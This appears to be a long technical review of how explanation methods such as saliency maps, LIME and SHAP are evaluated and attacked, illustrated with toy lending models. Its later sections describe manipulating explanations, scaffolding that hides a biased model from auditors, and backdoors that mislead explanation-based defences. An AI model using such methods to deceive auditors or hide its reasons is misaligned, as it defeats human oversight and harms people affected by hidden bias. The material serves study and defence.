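A viewer can't separate the model's errors from the explanation method's errors by looking at an explanation. If a saliency map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird, the model may rely on the bird, or it may rely on the sky and the method may be faulty. If the map highlights the sky, either the model or the method could be at fault. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, that judging by appearance gives the right answer in only one of these four cases.

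The same thing can happen with a loan if a program ranks features by how far the applicant is from the average. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), the distances are 0.3 for debt, 0.1 for income and 0 for tenure. This order matches that of the correct attributions, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, so a loan officer would see nothing wrong. But the program doesn't use the model, and it would produce the same ranking for a lender that ignored debt.

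### Sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. They proposed two checks that destroy what a model has learned and test whether the explanation changes.

The first check replaces the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. At each stage, the tester compares the new explanation map with the original. A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. The second check shuffles the labels on the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can reach over 95% accuracy on those images only by memorizing the false labels, and it does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should differ from those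 of a network trained on the correct labels.

The distance program fails the first check. If the tester replaces the credit formula's weights with 5, 0.5 and −2, the correct attributions become 0.5 for income, −0.15 for debt and 0 for tenure, but the program still ranks debt first.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the checks on a large photograph classifier and on smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits and clothing.

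| Method | How it scores a pixel or region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score for each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |
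| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a baseline image and the input, then multiplies by the difference | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, the outline of a bird remained visible even after the testers randomized several blocks of layers. The signs of the attributions did change, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the testers randomized the top layers, but the maps still looked similar when they used absolute values. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input or something close to it, so the shape of the input stays visible whatever the gradient is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomized weights.

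Randomization checks can give misleading results. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that maps of pure random noise get excellent results, because two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common. A faithful method may also do badly if the tester randomizes only the later layers. The earlier layers still filter out the same parts of the input, so a faithful map should leave the same regions blank. A similar problem arises in networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Randomizing one layer of such a network may barely affect its output, in which case a faithful explanation should barely change either.

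Guided backpropagation did poorly when Binder and colleagues randomized the model, but it beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients when they covered parts of the image instead. They accept that an explanation should depend on what the model has learned, but argue that randomization checks are a poor way to rank methods.

A sanity check is therefore best at catching an explanation method that ignores the model, and passing the check proves much less than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed considerably after the model's weights were randomized, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the result only shows that the maps depend on the weights.

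### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks a single explanation by removing the features that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. A model needs some value for every feature, so "removing" one usually means replacing it with a neutral value, such as the average.

For the applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), setting debt to the average of 0.5 lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.6 and changes the decision from approval to refusal. Setting income to the average lowers the score to 0.1, so the applicant is still approved. Setting tenure to the average changes nothing. These falls of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 match the three attributions. It is better to record the score than only the decision, because income would seem to have no effect if the tester could see only "approved" or "refused".

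To draw a deletion curve, the tester removes the features one after another, most important first, without putting any back. Let f(xₖ) be the score after k of the n features have gone. The area under the curve is

deletion = (1/n) × Σ ½[f(xₖ₋₁) + f(xₖ)], for k from 1 to n

A lower area is better because it means the score fell early. An insertion curve starts from the average applicant and restores the real values in the same order, so a higher area is better.

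| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, tenure | 0.3, −0.6, −0.8, −0.8 | −0.55 | −0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Tenure, income, debt | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, −0.8 | 0.05 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.6, 0.3 | −0.55 |

The curves use only the order of the features, so an explanation that gave debt 0.21 and income 0.20 would get the same result as the correct one. The distance program would also get a perfect result for this applicant, so the tester needs to try others. For an applicant at (0.5, 0.4, 0.7), the program ranks tenure first, although debt adds 0.3 to the score and tenure only 0.2.

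### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input x, φ is the explanation, and E means the average over many such changes. φ · I is the fall in score that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. The numbers in φ have to be rates of change, such as the credit model's gradient (2, −3, 1). The attributions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0 cannot be used because they already include the applicant's distance from the average. The gradient predicts every change in the credit score correctly, so its infidelity is zero.

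Suppose an explanation method wrongly returns (3, −3, 0) for this model. If the tester lowers income alone by 0.1, the explanation predicts that the score will fall by 0.3, but it falls by 0.2, a squared error of 0.01. If the tester lowers both income and tenure by 0.1, the score falls by 0.3, as predicted, and the error is zero. The incorrect explanation would therefore have zero error in a test that always changed income and tenure by the same amount. A tester might do this to imitate records in which the two are always equal.

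The choice of changes can also decide which explanation method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient has the lowest infidelity when the tester makes tiny changes to single features. When the tester replaces certain random groups of features, the best explanation is the Shapley values, which divide credit among features using a rule from game theory and which SHAP approximates. For images, they suggest removing whole square patches, because a model can often predict a single missing pixel from its neighbours.

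### Maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate

The two main measures of stability compare the explanation of an input with explanations of other inputs close to it. Write Φ(x) for the explanation of input x, and let r be the largest distance the tester allows. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within that distance:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖, over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

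The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed for explanations, divides by the size of the change to the input:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, over the same changes, excluding δ = 0

With r = 0.1 and ℓ2 lengths, the credit model's attributions change most when debt moves by the full 0.1. Debt has a weight of −3, so its attribution changes by 0.3. Maximum sensitivity is therefore 0.3, and the local Lipschitz estimate is 3. If the lender instead uses the gradient as its explanation, both measures are zero, because the gradient is (2, −3, 1) for every applicant. Both explanations are correct, so a tester should compare stability only between explanations of the same kind.

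A low value is not always good. An explanation that gave every feature a 1, whatever the model or applicant, would be perfectly stable but useless. Yeh and colleagues therefore measure infidelity as well as stability. They found that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs usually made it both more stable and more faithful. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that a reasonable value depends on the use. If a network treats applicants differently above and below some debt level, a faithful explanation should change at that level.

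Finding the maximum requires a search, because random sampling can easily miss the worst case, as it did with attacks on the credit model. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) follows the gradient where the explanation method allows it, and otherwise uses Bayesian optimization, which seeks a maximum with few queries. In its tests, even minimal random noise visibly changed the explanations from popular methods. An attacker could run a similar search to distort an explanation.

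### Models with known reasons

Testers can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose reasons they already know. For example, a tester can run LIME or SHAP on the credit formula and compare the output with the correct attributions. A tester can also write a rule that uses only one feature and check whether the explanation ranks that feature first.

Even here, the tester has to define the right answer carefully. Rawal and colleagues criticize the common practice of using a linear model's weights as the correct explanation for every case. For example, an applicant at (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) has average debt. Compared with the average applicant, income contributes 0.6 and debt contributes nothing, although debt ranks first by weight. A tester who relied on the weights would mark a correct explanation as wrong. Rawal and colleagues also object that measures that compare only the order of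 features cannot distinguish a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.98 from one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

Some tests use data with known reasons instead of a model with known reasons. For example, people mark the object in each photograph, and an explanation scores well if it highlights the marked area. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness. If a model recognizes boats by the water around them, an explanation that correctly highlights the water will score poorly. The test may also reward an explanation that always highlights the middle of the picture, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

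### Inputs the model never saw

The main objection to deletion is that it creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a tester covers part of a photograph with a grey square, the model's confidence may fall because the picture is strange, even if the hidden part didn't matter. The objection also applies to infidelity when the changes to the input are large.

In the lender example, each past customer's income equalled their tenure. Model A has weights of 2 for income and 1 for tenure, while Model B has a weight of 3 for income and ignores tenure. Both give a past customer at (0.8, 0.2, 0.8) a score of 1.0. Setting income to the average creates an applicant at (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), unlike any in the records, and lowers Model A's score by 0.6 and Model B's by 0.9. These falls correctly reveal the weights because the formulas are so simple. A neural network may behave erratically so far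 from its training data, and the tester could mistake this for evidence of what it normally relies on.

One response is to replace the removed features with more realistic values. Binder and colleagues replaced patches of an image with a blurred copy, which looks more natural than a blank square. For other data, the tester can choose a replacement that fits the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the conditional approach. The marginal approach draws a replacement without regard to the other features, and the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

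The conditional approach has problems too. If tenure is 0.8 and income has always equalled tenure, income can only be replaced with 0.8. The input then stays the same, so income seems to have no effect in either model. With real data, the tester also has to estimate how all the features depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many features.

Another reply is to retrain the model so that it becomes used to missing features. Hooker and colleagues proposed such a test, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

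1. Explain the model's prediction for every training and test example.
2. In each example, replace the top-ranked share t of the features with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing the same share of features at random.

The loss is accuracy(original model) − accuracy(model retrained without the top share t), and a larger loss counts in favour of the explanation. But the retrained model is not the model being explained. If the lender removes income and retrains, the new model can use tenure, which has the same values in the records, and lose no accuracy. By ROAR's measure, income would seem unimportant to Model B, even though it has a weight of 3 in Model B's formula. ROAR mainly measures how much information the removed features held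 that the remaining features did not.

Rawal and colleagues propose a test, AXE, that needs neither altered inputs nor a known correct explanation. For each case, the tester takes the features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the real cases most similar to it on those features alone. The tester then uses the model's decisions on these neighbours to guess its decision on the original case. The AXE score is the share of correct guesses, so a good explanation picks out features that would let people predict what the model will do.

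One test of AXE used lending and criminal-justice data, with models that decided by a single protected characteristic, such as sex or race, and were designed to mislead LIME or SHAP. A good measure should give a higher score to an explanation that ranks the protected characteristic first than to one that ranks an irrelevant feature first. AXE did so in all ten comparisons. A measure of how much the output changes when the tester alters the top-ranked features failed in three, and the same measure applied to the lowest-ranked features failed in seven.

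The result is promising, but the test comes from the paper that proposed AXE. It also used a model that relies on one feature, which suits AXE because AXE measures how well one feature predicts decisions. AXE can also fail to distinguish a feature the model uses from one that only predicts its decisions. In the lender's records, tenure predicts Model B's decisions exactly as well as income does, so an explanation that ranks tenure first would get the same mark as one that ranks income first, although Model B does not use tenure. A deletion test would expose the error, but only by inventing an unusual applicant. The deletion test is probably still the better choice for an auditor who wants to know what a model relies on. AXE is more suitable if the explanation is meant to help customers predict decisions.

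### How many measures exist

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed a new or modified way to evaluate explanations without human judges. They merged these proposals into 41 groups and sorted the groups by the quality tested, the type of explanation, and how far the tester has to interfere. The qualities are brevity, agreement with human expectations, coverage, faithfulness, stability, consistency between repeated runs, and efficiency. Faithfulness has the most measures, with 18 groups directly about it and three more partly so. The type of explanation matters because a feature attribution, for example, needs different tests from an explanation in words.

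| What the tester does | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the explanation and the input | 13 | Counting the features in the explanation |
| Also observes the model | 13 | Timing the explanation method |
| Alters the input | 7 | Deletion |
| Alters or retrains the model | 6 | Sanity checks, ROAR |
| Uses special data or a special model | 2 | A model with known reasons |

The tests in the first three rows check a particular explanation from the model in use, while those in the last two check an explanation method in general. A lender who wants to know whether the explanation given for one customer is right therefore needs a test like deletion, even if the method has already passed a sanity check elsewhere.

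Few of the measures have a threshold for a good result. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several measures that work differently and comparing the results with those of random explanations. Some researchers combine the results into a single score, but they have not agreed on how.

### Why the measures disagree

Explanation methods often give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Measures of faithfulness, which should help researchers choose between conflicting explanations, often conflict too.

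Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity and two other common measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The other two apply to an explanation that simply picks out some of the features:

sufficiency = (full score) − (score with only those features)

comprehensiveness = (full score) − (score without those features)

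Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. Suppose a lender's model starts with a score of 0.2, adds 0.5 if the applicant has a guarantor, owns a home, or both, and adds 0.2 for a steady job. An applicant who has all three gets a score of 0.9. The lender wants to give one reason for the approval.

| Reason | Score with only this | Sufficiency | Score without this | Comprehensiveness |
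|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Steady job | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favor different reasons here, and both calculations are correct. The guarantor is the better reason by sufficiency because a guarantor alone brings the score most of the way to full. But losing the guarantor would not change the score, since the applicant also owns a home, so the job is the better reason by comprehensiveness.

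Experiments show the same problem on real models. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology and found that measures for saliency maps do not all capture the same notion of faithfulness. Chan and colleagues compared measures by how often they rated faithful explanations above random ones. Azzolin and colleagues question whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for graph neural networks, which work on data about linked items. Rawal and colleagues compared eight existing measures on credit and justice data and found that none reliably separated random explanations from those produced by real methods.

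Better experiments could reduce the part of this disagreement that comes from poor measurement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the rest comes from the idea of faithfulness itself, which leaves open what an explanation claims about the model and which comparisons would test that claim. Someone has to settle these points for each use and give reasons.

Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse, listing the principal reasons. They examine one US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons, which ranks possible lists by the average contribution of their features. The form and purpose of the notice justify some of the bank's choices but leave others open. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs reasons that, if changed, would alter the decision. A regulator looking for a banned characteristic needs to know whether the model uses it at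 all, and comprehensiveness alone could miss this. If having a guarantor were the banned characteristic in the example above, its comprehensiveness would be zero.

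## Can an explanation be changed while the prediction stays the same?

An attacker can often change a model's explanation without changing its prediction, by tampering with the input, the data or the model. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, survey more than 50 papers on such attacks and write the basic goal as two conditions. For a model f, an explanation method g and an input x that the attacker changes to x′, they are:

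f(x′) ≈ f(x)

g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x)

This attack has to change the explanation while keeping the prediction close to the original, whereas an ordinary evasion attack only has to change the prediction. A tester must specify numerically how close the prediction has to stay and how much the explanation has to differ. For the lender, the score might have to stay within 0.01 of its original value while a different feature ranks first in the explanation.

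The survey sorts the attacks by what the attacker changes.

| What the attacker changes | What this could look like at the lender |
|---|---|
| The input | An applicant adjusts several figures so that the score stays the same but debt is no longer the main reason |
| The data used to explain | The lender compares the applicant with someone else |
| The training data | Someone adds false past borrowers, and the retrained model reaches similar scores for different reasons |
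| The model | The lender switches to another formula that gives every past customer the same score |
| The model and the input | An insider trains a network to give a false explanation whenever tenure is exactly 0.377 |
| Only the explanation | The lender publishes simple rules that predict its decisions but omit the real reason |

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried the last kind on a model of bail decisions. They could write several sets of rules that matched the model closely but gave different reasons, because correlated features can replace one another. According to Baniecki and Biecek, the choice of rules considerably affected people's trust in the model, which fell when the rules included race or gender and rose when they included features clearly relevant to bail. In another experiment, Schneider and colleagues asked 140 people to judge whether a model had classified film reviews correctly,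 and manipulated explanations misled many of them.

### Two correct explanations of one score

Suppose a lender scores a couple's joint application by the higher of their two incomes, f = max(x₁, x₂). If their incomes are (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51. A tiny change in the first income changes the score by the same amount, while a tiny change in the second doesn't affect it, so the gradient is (1, 0). If the first income falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01, the incomes become (0.50, 0.51). The score is still 0.51, but the gradient is now (0, 1).

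This explanation is extremely unstable. It changed by a length of √2 when the input changed by 0.01 × √2, so the local Lipschitz estimate is at least 100. If the two incomes were only 0.001 apart, the same swap would raise that bound to 1,000, and the bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Yet both gradients are correct, so instability alone does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The model itself may rely on different features at the two points.

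A correct gradient can still be misread. The couple might take (1, 0) to mean that the second income is irrelevant, but if the first partner lost their job, the score would fall only to 0.50. Shapley values with a baseline of zero income reflect this better, assigning 0.26 to the first income and 0.25 to the second, then 0.25 and 0.26 after the swap. A tester who finds an unstable explanation should therefore check both versions for faithfulness before blaming the explanation method, and ask whether that method suits the reader's question.

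### Attacks on the input

Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou with the first attack designed to change explanations. It resembles projected gradient descent, but it increases the change in the explanation instead of the model's loss:

1. Measure how far the current explanation is from the original.
2. Work out which direction of change in each pixel would increase that distance, and move every pixel a small step that way.
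3. Bring every pixel back within the budget ε.
4. Repeat, and accept the result only if the predicted class is the same as before.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" describes attacks on image classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that change the explanation while the prediction stays the same. The explanations came from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each part of a network with its activity on a reference input. The paper attributes the weakness mainly to the networks themselves, which are also vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

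Step 2 can fail for the same reason as other gradient attacks. The gradient of the couple's score is (1, 0) until the incomes are equal, so a tiny change to the incomes usually leaves the explanation unchanged and doesn't show the attacker which direction to move. Many neural networks have thousands of similar kinks because they use ReLU, which is max(z, 0). An attacker can avoid this problem by using a smooth copy of the model to find a direction, then testing the altered input on the real model.

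Dombrowski and colleagues used geometry to explain why such a small move can change an explanation so much. The inputs that produce a given output form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the contour keeps the output constant but turns the gradient wherever the contour bends, and at a sharp bend a short move turns it a long way. The couple's contour for 0.51 has two straight sides that meet at a right angle at (0.51, 0.51). The point (0.51, 0.50) is just below that corner and (0.50, 0.51) just to the left of it, so moving between them turns the gradient by 90 degrees.

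In an image classifier, the contour is a surface with thousands of dimensions, so it can bend in far more directions. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, reports that Dombrowski and colleagues used the surface's greatest curvature to prove a limit on how much the explanation can change near a given input. In later work they derived a similar limit from the Hessian, the table of the model's second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes. Adding up the size of the Hessian along a path from x to x′ gives an upper limit on how much the gradient can change between them. The proof covers plain gradients but not the common kind of saliency map that takes absolute values and combines the three colours of each pixel.

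The credit formula's contours are flat, so an attacker can change its attributions, measured relative to the average applicant, but not its gradient. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), debt contributes 0.9 and income 0.2. An attacker needs a budget of 0.14 to make income contribute as much as debt while keeping the score at 0.3. This moves the applicant to (0.74, 0.34, 0.64), where income and debt contribute 0.48 each and tenure 0.14. Reversing the decision takes a budget of only 0.05. Noppel cites a similar finding for neural networks, where changing an explanation takes at least as large a perturbation as changing a prediction.

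### Smoothing

If sharp bends cause the trouble, one remedy is to smooth them out. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the gradients over many noisy copies of the input, typically about 50. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the couple's explanation is about (0.53, 0.47) before the swap and (0.47, 0.53) after.

A developer can also smooth the model by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a similar function without the kink. For the couple, this replaces max(x₁, x₂) with

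(1/β) × log(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂))

where a larger β keeps the function closer to the original.

| Function | Score at both points | Gradient at (0.51, 0.50) | Gradient at (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.510 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Smooth, β = 100 | 0.513 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Smooth, β = 10 | 0.574 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

Smoothing the function makes the explanation more stable but the copy of the model less accurate. If the lender uses the smooth function only for explanations, it explains a slightly different model from the one that makes the decisions. If it uses the function for decisions too, some scores change. Noppel prefers softplus to SmoothGrad because softplus needs only one run of the model per explanation.

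An attacker who knows about the smoothing can search for inputs that change the smoothed explanation, so a test that attacks only the unsmoothed version is too easy. Levine, Singla and Feizi prove that, with a stated probability, a certain share of the top-ranked features stays the same for every input within a given distance of the original. This guarantee doesn't depend on the attack method, so it covers adaptive attacks that change only the input and stay within that distance.

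A ReLU network allows another guarantee, because its gradient is constant until the input reaches the nearest kink. For the couple at (0.51, 0.50), that kink is 0.01 ÷ √2, or about 0.007, away. The explanation is certain to stay (1, 0) within that distance, but few owners would find such a small guarantee useful. Both guarantees are for gradient-based explanations, and Noppel lists extending them to other methods as an open problem.

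### Combining several explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen proposed averaging the results of several explanation methods. If an attacker changes only one of four explanations, the average moves a quarter as far as that explanation does. In the example that Baniecki and Biecek reproduce, an attack on guided backpropagation made that method's map resemble the map for another image, while an average of three other methods changed much less.

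That attack targeted one method, so it was not an adaptive test of the average. Noppel warns that attacks sometimes transfer between related methods, especially if the attacker plans for it. He has built a manipulated model that fools three methods at once. Averaging probably helps most when the attacker does not know which methods the owner uses. Noppel also mentions picking the method at random for each explanation, which would at least stop the attacker from preparing for only one method.

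### Changing the data

The lender can change an explanation by choosing another baseline, without changing the model or the applicant's data. SHAP normally uses a sample of comparison cases as its baseline, so whoever supplies the sample can influence the explanation.

Baniecki and Biecek have attacked SHAP in this way, using models trained on heart disease and apartment price data. Their genetic algorithm makes random changes to many candidate data sets and keeps the most successful. Baniecki and other colleagues also attacked a plot of how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. For a model that predicted the risk of a heart attack, they could either hide the apparent effect of sex or make it look suspicious by altering three other features in the data. Laberge and colleagues showed that a biased selection of real records can be enough, without any false ones. The survey found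 no defence that clearly addressed these attacks. An auditor could at least draw the comparison sample independently instead of accepting the lender's.

It is harder to poison the training data so that the finished model gives false explanations. Noppel describes one attack that surrounds chosen cases with poisoned examples, which takes a lot of work and affects only a few explanations. A student he supervised managed a broader attack, but it needed about 100 rounds of optimization for each batch of training data, and the victim had to train only on poisoned images. Using a different graphics card or changing the order of the batches made the attack fail.

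### Changing the model

An attacker who controls the model has a much easier job. Recall the lender whose past customers all had equal income and tenure. Every formula of this form gives those customers the same scores:

score = (2 + c) × income − 3 × debt + (1 − c) × tenure − 0.8

Model A has c = 0 and Model B has c = 1. For the past customer at (0.8, 0.2, 0.8), income and tenure together contribute 0.9 relative to the average applicant, and the lender can choose how to divide this between them by changing c. Setting c = 1 assigns all of it to income, and setting c = −2 assigns all of it to tenure. If a regulator objected to the use of tenure, the lender could switch to Model B without changing any past decisions, and each model's explanation would be correct for its own formula.

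Heo, Joo and Moon did something similar with three kinds of neural network for classifying photographs. They trained each network further to keep its predictions accurate while bringing its explanations closer to what the attacker wanted. Noppel reports that they could make a network show the same chosen explanation for any image, or swap the explanations for two classes. An accuracy test would not reveal this. The weight-randomization check probably wouldn't either, because the false explanations come from what the network has learned and would disappear when its weights were randomized.

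Anders and colleagues propose a defence that keeps only the part of an explanation that concerns changes seen in real data. In the lender's records, income and tenure always move together, so the defence gives them equal weight. Model A's gradient (2, −3, 1) and Model B's gradient (3, −3, 0) both become (1.5, −3, 1.5). This stops the lender from altering the explanation by switching formulas, but it also prevents the auditor from seeing that Model B ignores tenure, which matters when a well-paid new recruit applies.

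Another defence replaces some of a network's internal layers after the owner receives the network. Noppel says it is unknown whether this works against an attacker who expects the defence. Fine-pruning removes certain parts of a network and retrains the rest on clean data. Noppel is also unsure about this method, because it assumes that a manipulation depends on a few unusually active parts.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

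Many of the altered cases that LIME and SHAP submit to a model look unlike any real case. Slack and colleagues exploited this difference, which lets a dishonest owner use one model for real people and another for the explanation method.

Suppose the lender decides purely by sex but wants to hide it. Each of its real applicants has equal values for income and tenure, so it decides by sex when the two values are equal and uses the credit formula otherwise. LIME adds random noise to the features, so its queries almost never keep the two equal. The answers it receives therefore come almost entirely from the credit formula, and it reports that debt and income matter most. SHAP replaces random groups of features. In this small example, about half of these groups would leave income and tenure equal, so SHAP would still partly detect the use of sex. In data with many linked features, few of its queries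 would resemble real applicants.

Slack and colleagues learned the rule from data. They altered real records as LIME or SHAP would, labelled each record as real or altered, and trained a detector to tell the two apart. The program sends records that the detector classifies as real to the biased model and the rest to a harmless one. Slack and colleagues assume that the auditor can query the program but not inspect it.

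*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) describes the original tests and repeats one of them. Slack and colleagues used three data sets: COMPAS (on reoffending), Communities and Crime, and German Credit. The biased models relied on race in the first two and on gender in the third. LIME and SHAP correctly ranked that feature first when they explained the biased models directly. When they explained the disguised versions, which made almost exactly the same decisions on real records, they gave more weight to irrelevant features.

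The disguise depends on how well the detector works, which Chauhan and colleagues measure by its F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of altered records that the detector catches, and the share of the records it flags that really are altered. Shares of 80% and 75%, for example, give an F1 of 2 × 0.8 × 0.75 ÷ (0.8 + 0.75), or about 0.77. In their repeat of the COMPAS test, the attack on LIME became much more successful once F1 passed about 0.75. The attack on SHAP began to work at an F1 of about 0.5 but improved more gradually.

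A contrastive test would catch the lender in the example. If an auditor changes only the applicant's sex, income still equals tenure, so the program treats both applications as real and the decision changes. The test would work less well if sex were closely linked to other features, because changing it alone would create an unusual applicant.

### Asking more realistic questions

Several defences are designed to make the altered cases harder to recognize. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues take SHAP's replacement values from cases near the one being explained, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja use programs trained to generate realistic data. Shrotri and colleagues let LIME users exclude impossible combinations. Carmichael and Scheirer instead look for unusual cases among the queries and remove them before computing the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek report that these defences made LIME or SHAP harder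 to fool with the original attack.

That evidence is limited because the survey matches each defence with existing attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker would train a new detector on the more realistic queries. If the generated cases still differed consistently from real ones, the detector could learn to recognize them. The lender's rule would fail completely only if the queries always kept income and tenure equal.

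Chauhan and colleagues propose SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. In their COMPAS test, what they call SHLIME's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, and then declined more gradually than LIME's. But they tested SHLIME only with the detectors built for LIME and SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need one built for SHLIME.

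Multiplying the values also means that if an attacker reduces either value for sex to zero, the product is zero even when the other method's value is correct. The paper treats SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, and multiplying two negative contributions gives a positive one. SHLIME's result justifies further testing, but not yet relying on the method to expose a dishonest owner.

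### Backdoors that disguise themselves

A saliency map can expose an ordinary backdoor by highlighting the pattern that triggers it, such as a sticker. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger trained networks in which the trigger controls the explanation as well as the prediction. Their attacks fall into three kinds, listed below with Baniecki and Biecek's names for them.

| Kind | Prediction with the trigger | Explanation with the trigger | Example with a stop sign |
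|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | Stays the same | Changes | The network reads "stop", but the map highlights the sky |
| Red herring | Changes | Changes to something misleading | The network reads "speed limit", and the map highlights an innocent corner |
| Full disguise | Changes | Stays like the original | The network reads "speed limit", and the map highlights the sign as usual |

Only the fooling attack aims to keep the prediction unchanged. The other two change the prediction and use the explanation to hide the change. Noppel and his co-authors tested backdoors on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, against gradient maps, GradCAM and a GradCAM variant. Noppel also describes a backdoor for a detector of malicious Android apps.

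Noppel reports that his backdoors defeated two defences that rely on explanations. SentiNet uses GradCAM to find a trigger, and Februus removes the region that GradCAM ranks highest and paints over the gap. The backdoors made GradCAM highlight the wrong place, so Februus removed a harmless region and left the sticker. This was an adaptive test, because the attackers designed the false explanations to exploit the defences' reliance on GradCAM. Defences that examine the network or the image without using explanations might do better, but Noppel found little research on whether they work against backdoors of this kind.

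### An attack that needs only predictions and explanations

Most attacks on the input need the model's gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, tested one that needs only the predictions and explanations that a service might show its users, along with a collection of other images. It works in a single step, without repeated adjustments:

1. Submit the original image, such as a dog, and find the class that the model ranks second, such as a cat.
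2. From the collection, choose the cat image about which the model is most confident.
3. Obtain an explanation for the cat image and select the share k of its positively rated colour values that rank highest.
4. Blend only those values into the dog image, giving the cat a weight of α and the dog a weight of 1 − α.

With α = 0.03, a pixel value of 100 in the dog image becomes 103 if the corresponding value in the cat image is 200. No value can change by more than 7.65, which is within the budget of 8/255 often used for CIFAR-10. At the largest setting tested, α = 0.15, a value can change by as much as 38, which a viewer might notice.

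Pesce and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs, using two networks and three explanation methods, and compared the attack with random noise. They added up the absolute changes in the explanation and divided the total by the size of the original explanation. The result can exceed 100%. These are the figures for DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, with α = 0.03:

| Share k | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
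|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 40% | 59.9% | 48.8% | 105.8% | 52.1% |

The model's confidence in its original prediction changed by less than two percentage points on average in every row. On ViT-B16, a transformer, the attack changed explanations about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, an older kind of network, it changed them only slightly more than noise did at 10% and less than noise did at 1%. Much of the change on ResNet-18 therefore seems to come from general instability, which accidental errors would also expose. The measure counts every change equally, so it does not show how often a reader would see a different reason for the prediction.

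### An attack on CLIP's explanations

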